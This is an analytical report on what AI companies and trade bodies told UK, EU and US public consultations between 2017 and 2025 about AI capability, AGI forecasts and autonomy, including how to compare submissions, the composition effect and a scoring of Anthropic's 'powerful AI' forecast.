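# What AI companies told public consultations about AI capability, 2017 to 2025

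## The consultations and how their replies can be compared

A public consultation is an invitation from a government or parliament to send in written views, usually before it makes a rule or settles a policy. Other names for it include call for evidence, request for comment and request for information. Officials publish questions and a deadline, anyone may answer, and the answers usually go online afterwards. An organisation's written reply is called a submission. Between 2017 and 2025 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States held a series of consultations on artificial intelligence, and the companies that build and sell AI answered many of them. Their submissions are a dated public record of what the industry told the people who might regulate it about what AI systems could do, how far they acted without a person, how dangerous they were and how well anyone could control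 them.

A reply's weight depends on who asked for it. In American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). The main American consultations on AI were looser, since the agencies asked general questions and had no proposed rule. In Britain, a parliamentary committee may call for evidence while it prepares a report, and a government department may consult on a white paper, a statement of planned policy. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, tends to ask several times. Before there was a draft of the EU AI Act, a set of ethics guidelines drew more than 500 submissions, a white paper drew comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders, and a preliminary assessment drew more than 130, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment*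 (2021).

### Who replies, and why

Companies were a small minority of respondents in two of the American consultations. Imbue, an AI company that had itself replied to a 2023 request about AI accountability, reported in *Where are the good policy ideas?* that 1,262 of the roughly 1,450 comments came from individuals, 52 from corporations and 31 from industry groups. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports 241 individuals, 30 firms and 9 trade associations among the 326 respondents to a 2024 request about open model weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model. In Britain, by contrast, most of the written replies to the 2023 white paper on AI came from a group that combines industry, business, trade associations and trade unions, with individuals second, according to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the official response from the Department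 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

Individuals submitted most of the comments that Tran and colleagues gathered from 40 American dockets on AI (a docket is the public file of one proposal or request), but businesses were the largest group among the longer comments. Of the 13,698 comments, 10,452 ran to less than two pages, and about four in five of those came from individuals. After Tran and colleagues set the short comments aside and removed form letters and supplementary attachments, 2,664 comments remained, 709 of them from businesses.

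Many firms speak through trade associations, which address government on behalf of their members. SIIA submitted its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) on behalf of roughly 375 companies in the information business. Seven national AI associations, including Germany's and Croatia's, signed the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Such documents presumably contain statements that most members could accept, so they are weak evidence of any one member's views. Including them can also lead to double counting, because a large company may reply in its own name and fund two or three associations that also reply.

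Short deadlines favour organisations with permanent policy staff, but even these organisations have complained about them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the roughly one-month comment period on open model weights. Euronews (2024) reported that trade associations asked for at least two more weeks to respond to an EU consultation on general-purpose AI, which opened on 30 July 2024 with a deadline of 10 September.

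The most obvious reason for a company to comment is to shape the rule, but research on whether this works is mixed. Early studies that Tran and colleagues review found little sign that business gains outsized influence by commenting, while later work with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do influence final rules. Another study in their review, covering 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment. Its author argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

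The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes a less innocent process, information capture, in which participants with money supply so much technical and legal material that they shape what the regulator knows. The evidence on AI only partly fits this account. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments in US rulemaking, classed 63% of industry comments as mainly economic in concern. Tran and colleagues found that AI comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a company can write technically about its own product without citing anything. But anyone using these documents as evidence about AI then often has only the company's word for how its system works. When businesses in the sample did cite their own research, 75 of 117 citations were to preprints,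 papers that had not yet passed peer review.

### What a submission can show about belief

A submission shows what a named organisation was willing to sign on a known date in answer to a known question, but not what anyone at the company thought. It is written for an official who may soon regulate the company, and at a large firm lawyers and policy staff have probably reviewed it. The engineers' estimate may be higher or lower, or they may disagree among themselves. A company might play down a capability because it is cautious, unaware of a rival's progress, or keen to avoid a duty, and the wording would be the same in each case.

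Comparing a company's consultation replies with its other statements is only limited help in working out what it believed, because investor filings, private lobbying papers and oral testimony have their own audiences and incentives. If a company tells investors that its systems will soon replace whole departments but tells a regulator that they only assist, a reader can't tell from the comparison which description the company believed.

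Even so, unlike private statements, the documents are public and dated, so a rival, a journalist or an official can compare an old one with a new one. A change in what a firm is willing to say publicly is worth explaining, whatever the firm believed.

### The main consultations

Ten consultations account for much of the record, and several of the totals depend on who counted and when. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a committee on AI in June 2017. The House of Lords' *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* reports that the committee had 207 pieces of written evidence by October. Its chairman put the total at about 225 in a November 2018 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018). A general election interrupted the parallel inquiry into algorithms by the Commons Science and Technology Committee, so UK Parliament's *Algorithms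 in decision-making* ends with two lists of evidence, 47 items from before the election and 31 from after it, with several organisations on both.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 409 written replies to the British government's 2023 white paper, or 359 without duplicates and blanks. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA (2024), reported 332 comments on open model weights, six more than Aaronson and Moreno counted. NTIA's accountability docket had 1,476 entries before Imbue removed duplicates, deletions and throwaway entries.

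The EU questionnaire accompanying the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) drew replies from bodies as different as AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe, and the accounting network PwC. JD Supra reported 304 pieces of feedback on the draft AI Act, and Tech Monitor said this was far more than other technology bills had attracted. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports "almost 430" replies to the 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI. NITRD, the federal office that handled the first White House request of 2025, posted 10,068 replies. For the second request, the only figure is "hundreds", from Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*.

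| Date | Body | What it asked about | Replies | Industry respondents include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | House of Lords AI committee | State of AI, its course over 5, 10 and 20 years, ethics, whether to regulate | 207 by October 2017 ; some 225 in all | Microsoft, IBM, Fujitsu, techUK |
| 2017 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Algorithms in public and business decisions, including bias | 78 published items, in two lists | Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla, techUK, CompTIA |
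| 19 February to 14 June 2020 | European Commission (White Paper) | Support for AI, options for a legal framework, safety and liability | More than 1,250 stakeholders | AmCham EU, PwC |
| To 6 August 2021 | European Commission (draft AI Act) | The text of the proposed law | 304 | European AI Forum |
| 29 March to 21 June 2023 | UK government (white paper) | 33 questions on a proposed framework for regulating AI | 409 received, 359 after cleaning | Microsoft, Stability AI, Hugging Face, SAP |
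| 2023 | NTIA (accountability) | How to hold AI systems and their makers to account | 1,476 on the docket, about 1,450 after cleaning | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, IBM |
| February to March 2024 | NTIA (open model weights) | Risks, benefits and policy for powerful models that anyone can download | 332 by NTIA's count | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| From 30 July 2024 | European Commission (general-purpose AI) | Transparency, copyright, risk assessment and internal governance, for a code of practice | Almost 430 | Model providers and industry bodies, unnamed in the Commission's announcement |
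| 6 February to 15 March 2025 | White House (AI Action Plan) | Priority actions to sustain American dominance in AI | 10,068 posted | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| 2025, second request | White House (regulatory barriers) | Which existing rules hold AI back | "Hundreds" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice, Consumer Technology Association |

### Four kinds of statement

Submissions mix several sorts of sentence, and each needs a different test. Four short phrases from real documents show the differences.

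*Transparent algorithms?* (The Register, 2017) quotes Google telling the Commons committee in 2017 that to review an algorithm's output "you need to know the data that is used as input". This is a capability claim, a statement about what AI systems can do now or will do by some date. Although it concerns what people can find out about a system rather than what the system can do, it counts because it describes the technology as it stood, and an engineer could have checked it at the time.

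A forecast is a capability claim about the future, so it can't be checked when it is made. The Royal Academy of Engineering, a professional body rather than a company, wrote in its April 2017 submission, *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017), that AI "will become pervasive" in most aspects of decision-making. It gave no date beyond the foreseeable future, so the forecast can never be fully refuted.

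Google also claimed in its submission that disclosing how a decision-making algorithm works "magnifies the risk of gaming and hacking". A risk claim like this links a fact about systems to a harm and to the likelihood of that harm, usually without giving a number. To test it, one would need to know how such attacks happen and how often.

A policy request is a statement about what the law should do. For example, Johnson & Johnson wrote in its 2023 reply to NTIA, which Imbue quotes, that "industry should be encouraged to self regulate". No experiment could show whether this is true, though experiments may bear on the reasons for it. Some requests look like descriptions, such as the European AI Forum's comment that the draft AI Act's definition of AI is "too broad", which is a request for a narrower one.

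The difficult cases are sentences that both describe AI and argue for a policy. The payroll company ADP, for example, argued to NTIA that self-regulation or "soft law" suited the near term, partly because "the field remains nascent". That description may well have been sincere, but it also leaves room for regulatory positioning, which means choosing how to describe a technology so that a preferred rule seems to follow. A careful reader records the description and the policy request separately, then asks whether the company would have described the technology the same way if it had wanted a different policy.

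### Why the replies do not line up

The replies are hard to compare partly because the governments asked different questions. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) asked respondents how they defined AI and what they expected over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and limited replies to six pages. The UK Parliament report explains that the Commons committee had begun with a campaigner's question about whether algorithms worsen or reduce bias. A firm that discussed bias in lending without mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) was answering the question it had been asked, so its silence is not evidence that it thought AGI was far off.

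The consultations also differ in format. The EU's White Paper survey offered fixed answers with text boxes beside them. The fixed answers are easy to average, and *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) averaged them into scores for concern about AI. But they give no wording from respondents to analyse, and the Commission chose the options.

The vocabulary also changed. In 2017 the usual word in Westminster was "algorithms", and Mozilla (2017), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned the Commons committee that even the terms for the subject "are not fixed". By 2023 the British government was asking about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. NTIA (2024) asked about "dual-use foundation models", and the EU asked that year about general-purpose AI. These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing, so the results of searching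 for any one of them across the eight years reflect changes in terminology as well as any changes in companies' views.

Sometimes the question itself contains a claim. Axios reports that in the second request of 2025, the White House science office suggested that rules may suit AI badly because they rest on "human-centered assumptions" such as mandatory human supervision. A company that agreed was accepting the government's account of autonomy, so it would be a mistake to count its reply as a change in the company's own thinking.

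The respondents changed as much as the questions. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, appears by name among the 78 published items of the Commons inquiry. OpenAI was then a small research laboratory with little to sell, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were both replying to NTIA. Many companies that use AI had also begun to reply to consultations. The British list of 2023 includes Microsoft and Stability AI, but also easyJet, Mastercard and the British Pest Control Association. These are all industry respondents, but they are so different that an average across their replies means very little.

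The record also has gaps, the most frustrating of which concerns the British white paper. In the foreword, the minister says that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the government's approach. Of those four, only Microsoft is on the official list of respondents, which is limited to the 207 people and organisations that used the online survey and agreed to be named. The other three may have been among the 150 respondents who replied by email, whom the government did not name, or they may have given their views in one of the many meetings. The public cannot tell, and has no text from the consultation to read. The department's summary is no substitute because it reports opinion in words such as "some", defined as between a tenth and a fifth of respondents.

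Smaller gaps are common. The reference numbers on the Commons committee's 47 earlier items run up to 74, but the committee cautions that its software generates the numbers and that they may be incomplete, so the missing numbers do not prove that anyone withheld a document. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that American agencies had not put online. NITRD removed proprietary material from the 2025 replies before posting them, which may have removed the details about firms' systems that would be most useful for studying capability claims. Imbue found company comments filed under the name of an individual employee, which a search by company would miss.

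### The composition effect

The average claim can change from one consultation to the next because different companies replied, even if no company changed its view. This is called the composition effect. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

The share of submissions that mention AGI can rise simply because different companies respond. In a hypothetical example, five companies answer a consultation in year one. Four sell office software and don't mention AGI, and the fifth is a research laboratory that does, so the share is 1 in 5, or 20%. In year two, the same five companies submit identical text, and three new laboratories also respond, each mentioning AGI. The share is now 4 in 8, or 50%, a rise of 30 percentage points. A headline saying that the industry had "come round" to AGI would be false, because no company changed what it said.

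The effect can also hide a real change. Suppose instead that one of the four software companies starts to write about AGI in year two, and the newcomers are five hospital groups that don't mention it. The overall share is 2 in 10, which is still 20%, even though the share among the five companies that replied both times has doubled from 20% to 40%.

The remedy is to make two separate comparisons. The first follows the same firm across years. Because the firm stays the same, this comparison correctly shows no change in the first invented case, and in the second it identifies the one company that did change. The other compares different firms in the same year. These firms are responding to the same state of the technology, and if they answered the same consultation, they also had the same questions, so differences between their replies suggest differences in their products, their customers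 or the rules they would like.

A company's replies from 2017 and 2025 are hard to compare directly because its business may have changed and the questions will have changed. A fairer comparison uses only its answers on a topic that both consultations raised. Few companies have a long enough record for this. Microsoft and IBM gave evidence to both parliamentary inquiries of 2017 and answered NTIA in 2023. For most purposes, the useful record for OpenAI and Anthropic begins in 2023.

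Google's replies on algorithms are a small example of how one company's position can be compared over time. In March 2021 it answered a call for information on algorithms from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a regulator whose concerns differed from those of the Commons committee. Google (2021) warned that disclosing the precise signals behind its rankings "opens up algorithms to manipulation by bad actors", and cited its own evidence of October 2017 in a footnote. Google had held the same position on this point for more than three years, although the question had changed. The best single source for comparing companies with each other is NTIA's accountability request of 2023, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and IBM all answered within the same few weeks.

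## General capability: from narrow tools to systems approaching AGI

Descriptions of AI capability often conflate level, which is how well a system does a task, with breadth, which is how many kinds of task it can do. The chess programs of the 1990s played at a very high level but could do almost nothing else. They were narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, while AGI would need breadth as well. In 2017 the British Parliament's main inquiry into AI treated AGI as a remote prospect. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American industry was approaching AGI.

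### What the Lords heard in 2017

Respondents and witnesses gave the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dozens of definitions of AI, according to its final report, *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee adopted the government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It added only that current systems can usually learn or adapt. The definition doesn't depend on how many kinds of task a system can do, so it covers a camera that learns to read number plates and would also cover a machine that could do any job.

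The committee therefore distinguished narrow from general AI separately. It described AGI as a machine that has, or convincingly simulates, all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and said that "artificial intelligence" in its report would normally mean narrow systems. It concluded that there had been "little to no progress" on AGI. The footnote to that sentence cites only the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

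Wooldridge described rapid development in machine learning over the previous decade in the University of Oxford's *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*. He attributed it to scientific breakthroughs, plentiful data and cheap computing power. Performance was improving quickly on one task after another, but systems were not becoming much more general.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also relied on academics for its other main judgement on the subject. It reported complaints that alarming coverage drew attention to threats that were still remote, such as superintelligent AGI, and cited John Naughton and Toby Walsh in a footnote. In the same pages, the committee cited companies mostly on what the public thought of AI. Ocado, an online grocer, was among those who blamed Hollywood and the press for an unduly negative view of AI, and Google was among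 those who found that people had inaccurate impressions of how it works. Quoting "little to no progress" as something the industry told Parliament in 2017 would therefore be wrong.

The committee also had historical reasons for caution. In the 1960s, some researchers expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In a 1973 review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, or at all. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists, but collapsed again when companies found them expensive to maintain. According to a historical appendix to the 2018 report, many people in the field still did not consider a general-purpose system a feasible goal.

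Members of the committee visited DeepMind on 13 September 2017 and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit, which is not a submission, lists among the company's objectives the world's first general-purpose learning machine, one that could "adapt to any task", but gives no date for it. The note also records that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend what future systems might do.

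This doesn't contradict Wooldridge, because having an aim is different from making progress towards it. DeepMind's demonstration that day shows how far its systems were from that aim. An algorithm called a Deep Q-Network learned the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games, until it could win more quickly than a human player. The learning method was fairly general, and DeepMind had applied it to dozens of other games. But every system it produced was narrow, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the one that had mastered Breakout could play nothing else.

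Julian Huppert, who sat on an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that none of the company's products in clinical use involved machine learning (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). He gave the example of Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury by comparing a patient's latest blood measurement with an earlier one. He expected the breakthroughs to come from image analysis, and called DeepMind's results on eye scans promising.

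When the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory in November 2017, its director, Christopher Bishop, told members that AI was overhyped. He also thought software development was going through a transformation comparable to the moment when engineers first noticed Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. His colleagues then demonstrated InnerEye, a narrow system for marking up medical scans. According to the committee's visit notes, it marked up a scan in 20 seconds, while an oncologist would have needed between 90 minutes and two days. InnerEye was therefore at least 270 times as fast at this one task, though an oncologist still had to check the result.

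Most of the firms that testified in person were not trying to build general systems. The contents list of the volume from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence shows sessions with IBM, SAP, Sage, NVIDIA, Fujitsu, Ocado and Dyson, but none with Google, DeepMind or Microsoft. A company that sells accounting software or vacuum cleaners has little reason to raise AGI, so its silence is weak evidence about when AGI might come.

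### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The language model GPT-3 made it harder to classify AI systems as narrow or general, because it could translate, summarise, answer questions and imitate many kinds of writing when given a few examples of what the user wanted. OpenAI began offering it to outside developers on 11 June 2020, three days before the consultation on the European Commission's White Paper closed, so hardly any respondents could have tried it in time.

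The Commission had not asked about such models either. Its White Paper proposed identifying high-risk AI by sector and use, and the draft AI Act of April 2021 also listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Neither had separate rules for a model whose maker does not choose its uses in advance. The Commission's totals count replies, not subjects, so they don't show how many respondents raised general models unprompted. A company's silence about these models would mean little in the 2020 replies, but somewhat more in the summer of 2021, when developers had been building on GPT-3 for a year.

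The European AI Forum complained that the draft Act defined AI too broadly. The draft counted statistical methods and old-fashioned expert systems as AI, so the dispute was over how much software the law would cover, not how general that software was. A law can define AI very broadly even when all the systems it regulates are narrow.

When the British government opened its white paper consultation on 29 March 2023, ChatGPT was four months old and GPT-4 had been out for two weeks. GPT-4 could translate, write programs, pass professional examinations and describe pictures. It fell between the Lords committee's two categories of 2018, since it could do more than one sort of task but was clearly not indistinguishable from a human mind. Officials and companies called such systems "foundation models", "frontier models" or "general-purpose AI". "General-purpose" describes how many uses a model has,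 and a model with many uses can still be mediocre at most of them. Calling a product general-purpose in 2023 therefore did not by itself amount to a claim that the company was close to AGI.

Parliament's questions changed with the technology. A second Lords committee called for evidence on large language models between July and September 2023, as techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* notes. Its report covered possible trends over the next three years, whereas the 2017 inquiry had asked about the next five, ten and twenty. The witnesses also changed. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records IBM and BT appearing in September, and the committee's transcript for 14 November records Microsoft and Meta. By then, Meta was developing large language models and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor.

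In oral evidence to the same inquiry, one witness rejected the idea behind AGI altogether. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the witness said that there is no universal form of intelligence that could "ever dominate", and that human intelligence is simply the kind that humans use. The witness said machine learning had advanced by using enormous amounts of human data to reconstruct human thinking. The objection also applies to any written forecast of AGI. If intelligence is not one quantity, there is no single threshold for machines to cross, and a forecaster has to list the abilities that count.

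In 2023, companies often described AI's benefits without specifying how capable it was. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a company paper on British policy and not a reply to a consultation, says in its foreword that AI has the potential to "solve society's biggest challenges" and to revolutionise work. This claim is broad, but it implies no particular level of ability, because people might solve those challenges with many narrow tools. It could also be true of the same technology that the payroll company ADP described to NTIA that year as still nascent.

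### Three replies to the White House

In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded within a week of each other to the White House's request for views on an AI Action Plan. All three were answering the same question and building frontier models, so the state of the technology explains little of the difference in how they described AI.

OpenAI used the strongest wording. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence", and that AGI would set off a cycle of productivity and further innovation. His five-page covering letter mentions AGI four times but does not define it or say how far off it is. The only future year in the letter is 2030, when, he wrote, China's ruling party means to have overtaken the United States. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform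 humans at most economically valuable work". If the letter had included that definition, an official could have asked what share of such work AI already did better than humans.

What the letter offers in place of a date is a set of three claims about the rate of progress. One is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Written out, with I for intelligence, R for resources and k for a constant, that is

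I ≈ k × log₁₀(R)

Multiplying the resources by ten adds k to the intelligence. Each further gain of k requires another tenfold increase, so two gains require 100 times the original resources and three require 1,000 times. On its own, this means steeply diminishing returns. Lehane countered with the belief that the economic value of each equal gain grows faster than exponentially, but he gave no figures.

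He also called the underlying scaling laws incredibly precise over many orders of magnitude. The best-known scaling laws accurately predict how a language model's errors in guessing the next piece of text shrink as its size, data and computing power grow. But that error rate is not intelligence, and the letter gives no unit for I. The formula works only if intelligence is a single quantity, which the witness in the Lords had denied about sixteen months earlier.

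Lehane also wrote that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every twelve months. He gave the example of a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would come to a factor of only about 22 over those sixteen or so months, so the fall in his example is roughly seven times larger. Lower prices bring AI to more people without making it more capable.

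His remaining claim comes closest to general capability. He wrote that computers once took about 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark (a standard test), then five, and now take one or two. He named no benchmarks. Models may be improving faster, or researchers may be writing tests closer to what models can already do. A high score also shows ability only on the kinds of question in the test.

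Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is just as enthusiastic and begins by calling AI's potential "nearly unlimited", but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI or forecast what models will be able to do. The sources for the opening sentence include the Nobel Prize in chemistry that Google DeepMind's leaders shared for predicting the structure of proteins, a major achievement of narrow AI.

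Google's numbers about the future were all for inputs. It said the computation used to train models had historically doubled every six months, and it expected the computation needed to run them to rise by orders of magnitude. It also cited a projection that the power demand of AI data centres would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. An official could check these figures but could not use them to tell whether the resulting models were any closer to matching a person. Google described AI by its applications, contrasting autocorrect with a tool for use in an emergency room.

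Google is unlikely to have left out AGI for lack of interest, since it already owned DeepMind when the laboratory told visiting peers about a machine for any task. The omission would be easier to understand from a trade association such as SIIA, which would have had to find a date for AGI that all of its roughly 375 members could endorse.

The firm that used AGI language in 2025 had no named submission in either parliamentary inquiry of 2017, and the firm whose language came closest did not exist in 2017. Part of the contrast between the two years is therefore due to different firms responding.

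### Anthropic's dated forecast

That younger firm was Anthropic, and its submission was the most specific of the three. Anthropic (2025) used the term "powerful AI" and defined it by four properties:

- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel laureates in most fields, with mathematics, engineering, computer science and biology among the examples;
- command of every interface that a person doing digital work can use, from text, audio and video to mouse, keyboard and the internet;
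- the ability to reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a highly capable employee would;
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic summed up these abilities as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list partly answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing, because people can examine each ability separately. Anthropic presented its model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an AI co-pilot for work such as programming and data analysis, and described powerful AI as a future system that would be a major advance on anything then available.

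On timing, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That range includes all of 2027, though people sometimes give it as late 2026 or early 2027. "Could" and "as soon as" make this an estimate of the earliest plausible date, so a failure to arrive by the end of 2027 would not strictly refute it. The introduction to the same document makes a much firmer prediction, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. As the basis for its forecast, Anthropic cited current research trajectories and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it set out no calculation.

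In early December 2026 the forecast window has only just opened, so it is too soon to call the forecast right or wrong. The property about intellectual ability is harder to score than it looks, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, computer science or engineering, three of the four disciplines Anthropic named. A scorer has to choose an equivalent, such as solving a famous open problem, and list the disciplines to count, since "most disciplines" has no fixed meaning.

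Even in fields that have a Nobel Prize, an AI can contribute to a winning result without having a winner's abilities. The AI behind the 2024 chemistry prize, which Google cited, predicted protein structures well enough to help its makers win, but it did only that kind of task. It met the level of ability in Anthropic's definition, which was written later, but not the breadth.

Mathematics raises a similar difficulty. Other mathematicians have already posed a famous conjecture and agreed that it matters, and they can check whether a proof is right. A laureate usually also had to decide what was worth working on and recognise which results were important. Anthropic's phrase "intellectual capabilities" covers both kinds of work, so a system that could only prove important conjectures posed by others would meet the description in mathematics on a narrow reading but not on a wider one.

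| Part of Anthropic's definition | What a scorer has to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability in mathematics, computer science and engineering | No Nobel Prize exists in these disciplines | Needs an agreed equivalent |
| Nobel-level ability in sciences that have a prize | The protein-structure AI behind the 2024 chemistry prize | Met by that system on one task, not across a discipline |
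| Reaching that level in "most disciplines" | No full list of disciplines given | Too vague |
| Working like a highly capable employee | No tasks or employer's standard given | Too vague |
| Using every digital interface | No success rate given | Too vague |
| Controlling equipment and robots | No machines or success rate given | Too vague |

Anthropic made the employee comparison in the property about long tasks, which concerns autonomy because it involves how long a system can work unaided. The comparison refers specifically to asking for clarification and feedback, which a test of finished work would measure only indirectly.

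The scores for the last two properties in the table depend almost entirely on how strictly one reads them. In October 2024, five months before the submission, Anthropic had released a feature that let Claude move a cursor, click and type. On a generous reading, the part about mice and keyboards was therefore already true when Anthropic submitted the forecast. On a strict reading, "all interfaces" is false if there is even one ordinary program that a model can't operate. Similarly, a single working connection to one robot arm might count as using laboratory equipment, or the model might have to run the whole laboratory. A success rate on a named set of programs and machines would have made both properties testable. Anthropic also meant the same system to have all four properties, so a protein predictor from one company and a chatbot from another that can move a cursor would not together count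 as powerful AI.

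## Autonomy: from assisting people to acting for them

A system's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step, which is separate from how capable it is. A thermostat can run a building's heating all winter but do nothing else, while a very capable chatbot may do nothing until someone types a question. In 2017 the companies mostly told governments that AI would augment people, and by 2025 some were describing systems that would work alone for days. The products did change in that time, but "autonomy" also covers several different things, so a company can truthfully deny that its products have one kind of autonomy while selling products that have another.

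### What autonomy can mean

Autonomy can mean running without step-by-step instructions, making decisions that take effect without human review or approval, or pursuing a goal over many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A spam filter, a credit-scoring system and a software agent that fixes bugs combine these features differently.

| System | Runs without step-by-step instructions | Decides without human approval | Pursues a goal over many steps |
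|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes, it moves messages to the junk folder before anyone reads them | No, it makes one judgement per message |
| Credit-scoring system | Yes | Depends on the lender | No, it produces one score per application |
| Software agent | Yes | Depends on the permissions its owner sets | Yes, it reads code, edits it, runs tests and tries again |

If a system's autonomy is judged by whether a person approves its actions, an old spam filter is more autonomous than a coding agent whose owner makes it ask before every command. Whether a person approves depends on the customer's procedures, which the vendor may not know and often doesn't control. Two banks can buy the same credit-scoring software, and one may automatically reject everyone below a cut-off while the other passes each score to a loan officer. A vendor that tells a government its AI only assists people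 is therefore partly making a claim about how its customers use it.

### The language of augmentation

IBM had chosen its terms before the British inquiries of 2017 began. In its reply to a 2016 White House request, quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company urged officials to approach AI as "Intelligence Augmentation". It also expected cognitive systems to progress from tool to assistant, then to collaborator, coach and mediator. A mediator acts on its own initiative much more than a tool does, so IBM was forecasting a gradual rise in autonomy, but it gave no dates.

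IBM was firmer in a position paper it released around the Davos meeting of January 2017. It said that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", according to IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won’t attain consciousness*. These are two very different predictions. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and "independent agency" could refer to any column of the table. If IBM meant that systems would not pursue a goal over many steps, it was wrong, because the coding agents of the 2020s do so. If it meant that systems would have no goals except those people give them, the prediction is much harder to check.

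IBM explained in *Learning to trust AI systems* that it preferred the term "augmented intelligence", for systems meant to augment human thought and not replicate it, because the machines of the industrial age had brought "major upheaval in labor markets" as well as progress. Its staff consistently used the phrase with officials. In testimony to the US Senate, which is not a consultation reply, IBM described practical applications that help people with "well-defined tasks". Hodac (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from the company's government affairs team, gave augmenting human intelligence as the purpose of AI.

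Other suppliers told the Lords much the same. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited written evidence from Fujitsu, the chip designer Arm and ITI, an American trade association, that AI would augment people in many jobs rather than replace them. It cited Microsoft for a different argument, that new jobs would appear even if AI automated many types of job entirely. By contrast, Contact Centre Systems Ltd predicted that the number of people needed to deal with customers would fall by around 40% (400,000 workers) by 2020 and 70% (700,000 workers) by 2025.

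These claims are about employment and don't settle whether a person must approve what the software does. The think tank Future Advocacy told the same committee that Accenture, a consulting firm, had automated 17,000 jobs without anyone losing their job, which an Accenture executive credited to retraining. So a company can automate a lot of work while keeping all its staff.

### Does a person decide?

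The language of augmentation fits an argument about liability. The argument is that AI only assists people and a person makes the decision, so the law that already holds people and companies responsible for their decisions and products is enough. In the early evidence, different firms made different parts of this argument, and some that agreed AI only assists people rejected the conclusion that existing law is enough.

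The case for AI that assists people was strongest in medicine. James Luke, an IBM engineer, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in oral evidence that a cancer specialist fifty years earlier might have had one or two hundred papers a year to review, and now faced thousands. If software picks out the relevant papers, the doctor still treats the patient but can't check what the software left out, because there are too many papers to read.

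Andrew de Rozairo of SAP, the business software company, said in the same session that AI was about "augmenting human effort". He described software that proposes likely matches between incoming payments and invoices, so that finance staff can spend their time on the exceptions. If they do, the software decides the ordinary matches without anyone checking them. He also described a recruitment tool that offers a shortlist of CVs based on the ones the employer picked last time. He said its users "do not have to think" and don't even recognise that AI is helping them. A manager still chooses from the list, but the software has in effect rejected every applicant it left off.

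Kriti Sharma of Sage, which makes accounting software, said more bluntly that algorithms were "deciding who gets hired, who gets fired, who gets promoted". Luke pointed out that a larger system might include a human in the loop. Yet in a note he added to the transcript, he imagined a driverless car saying "I made the decision to pull over to the side of the road", a decision nobody approves before the car acts on it.

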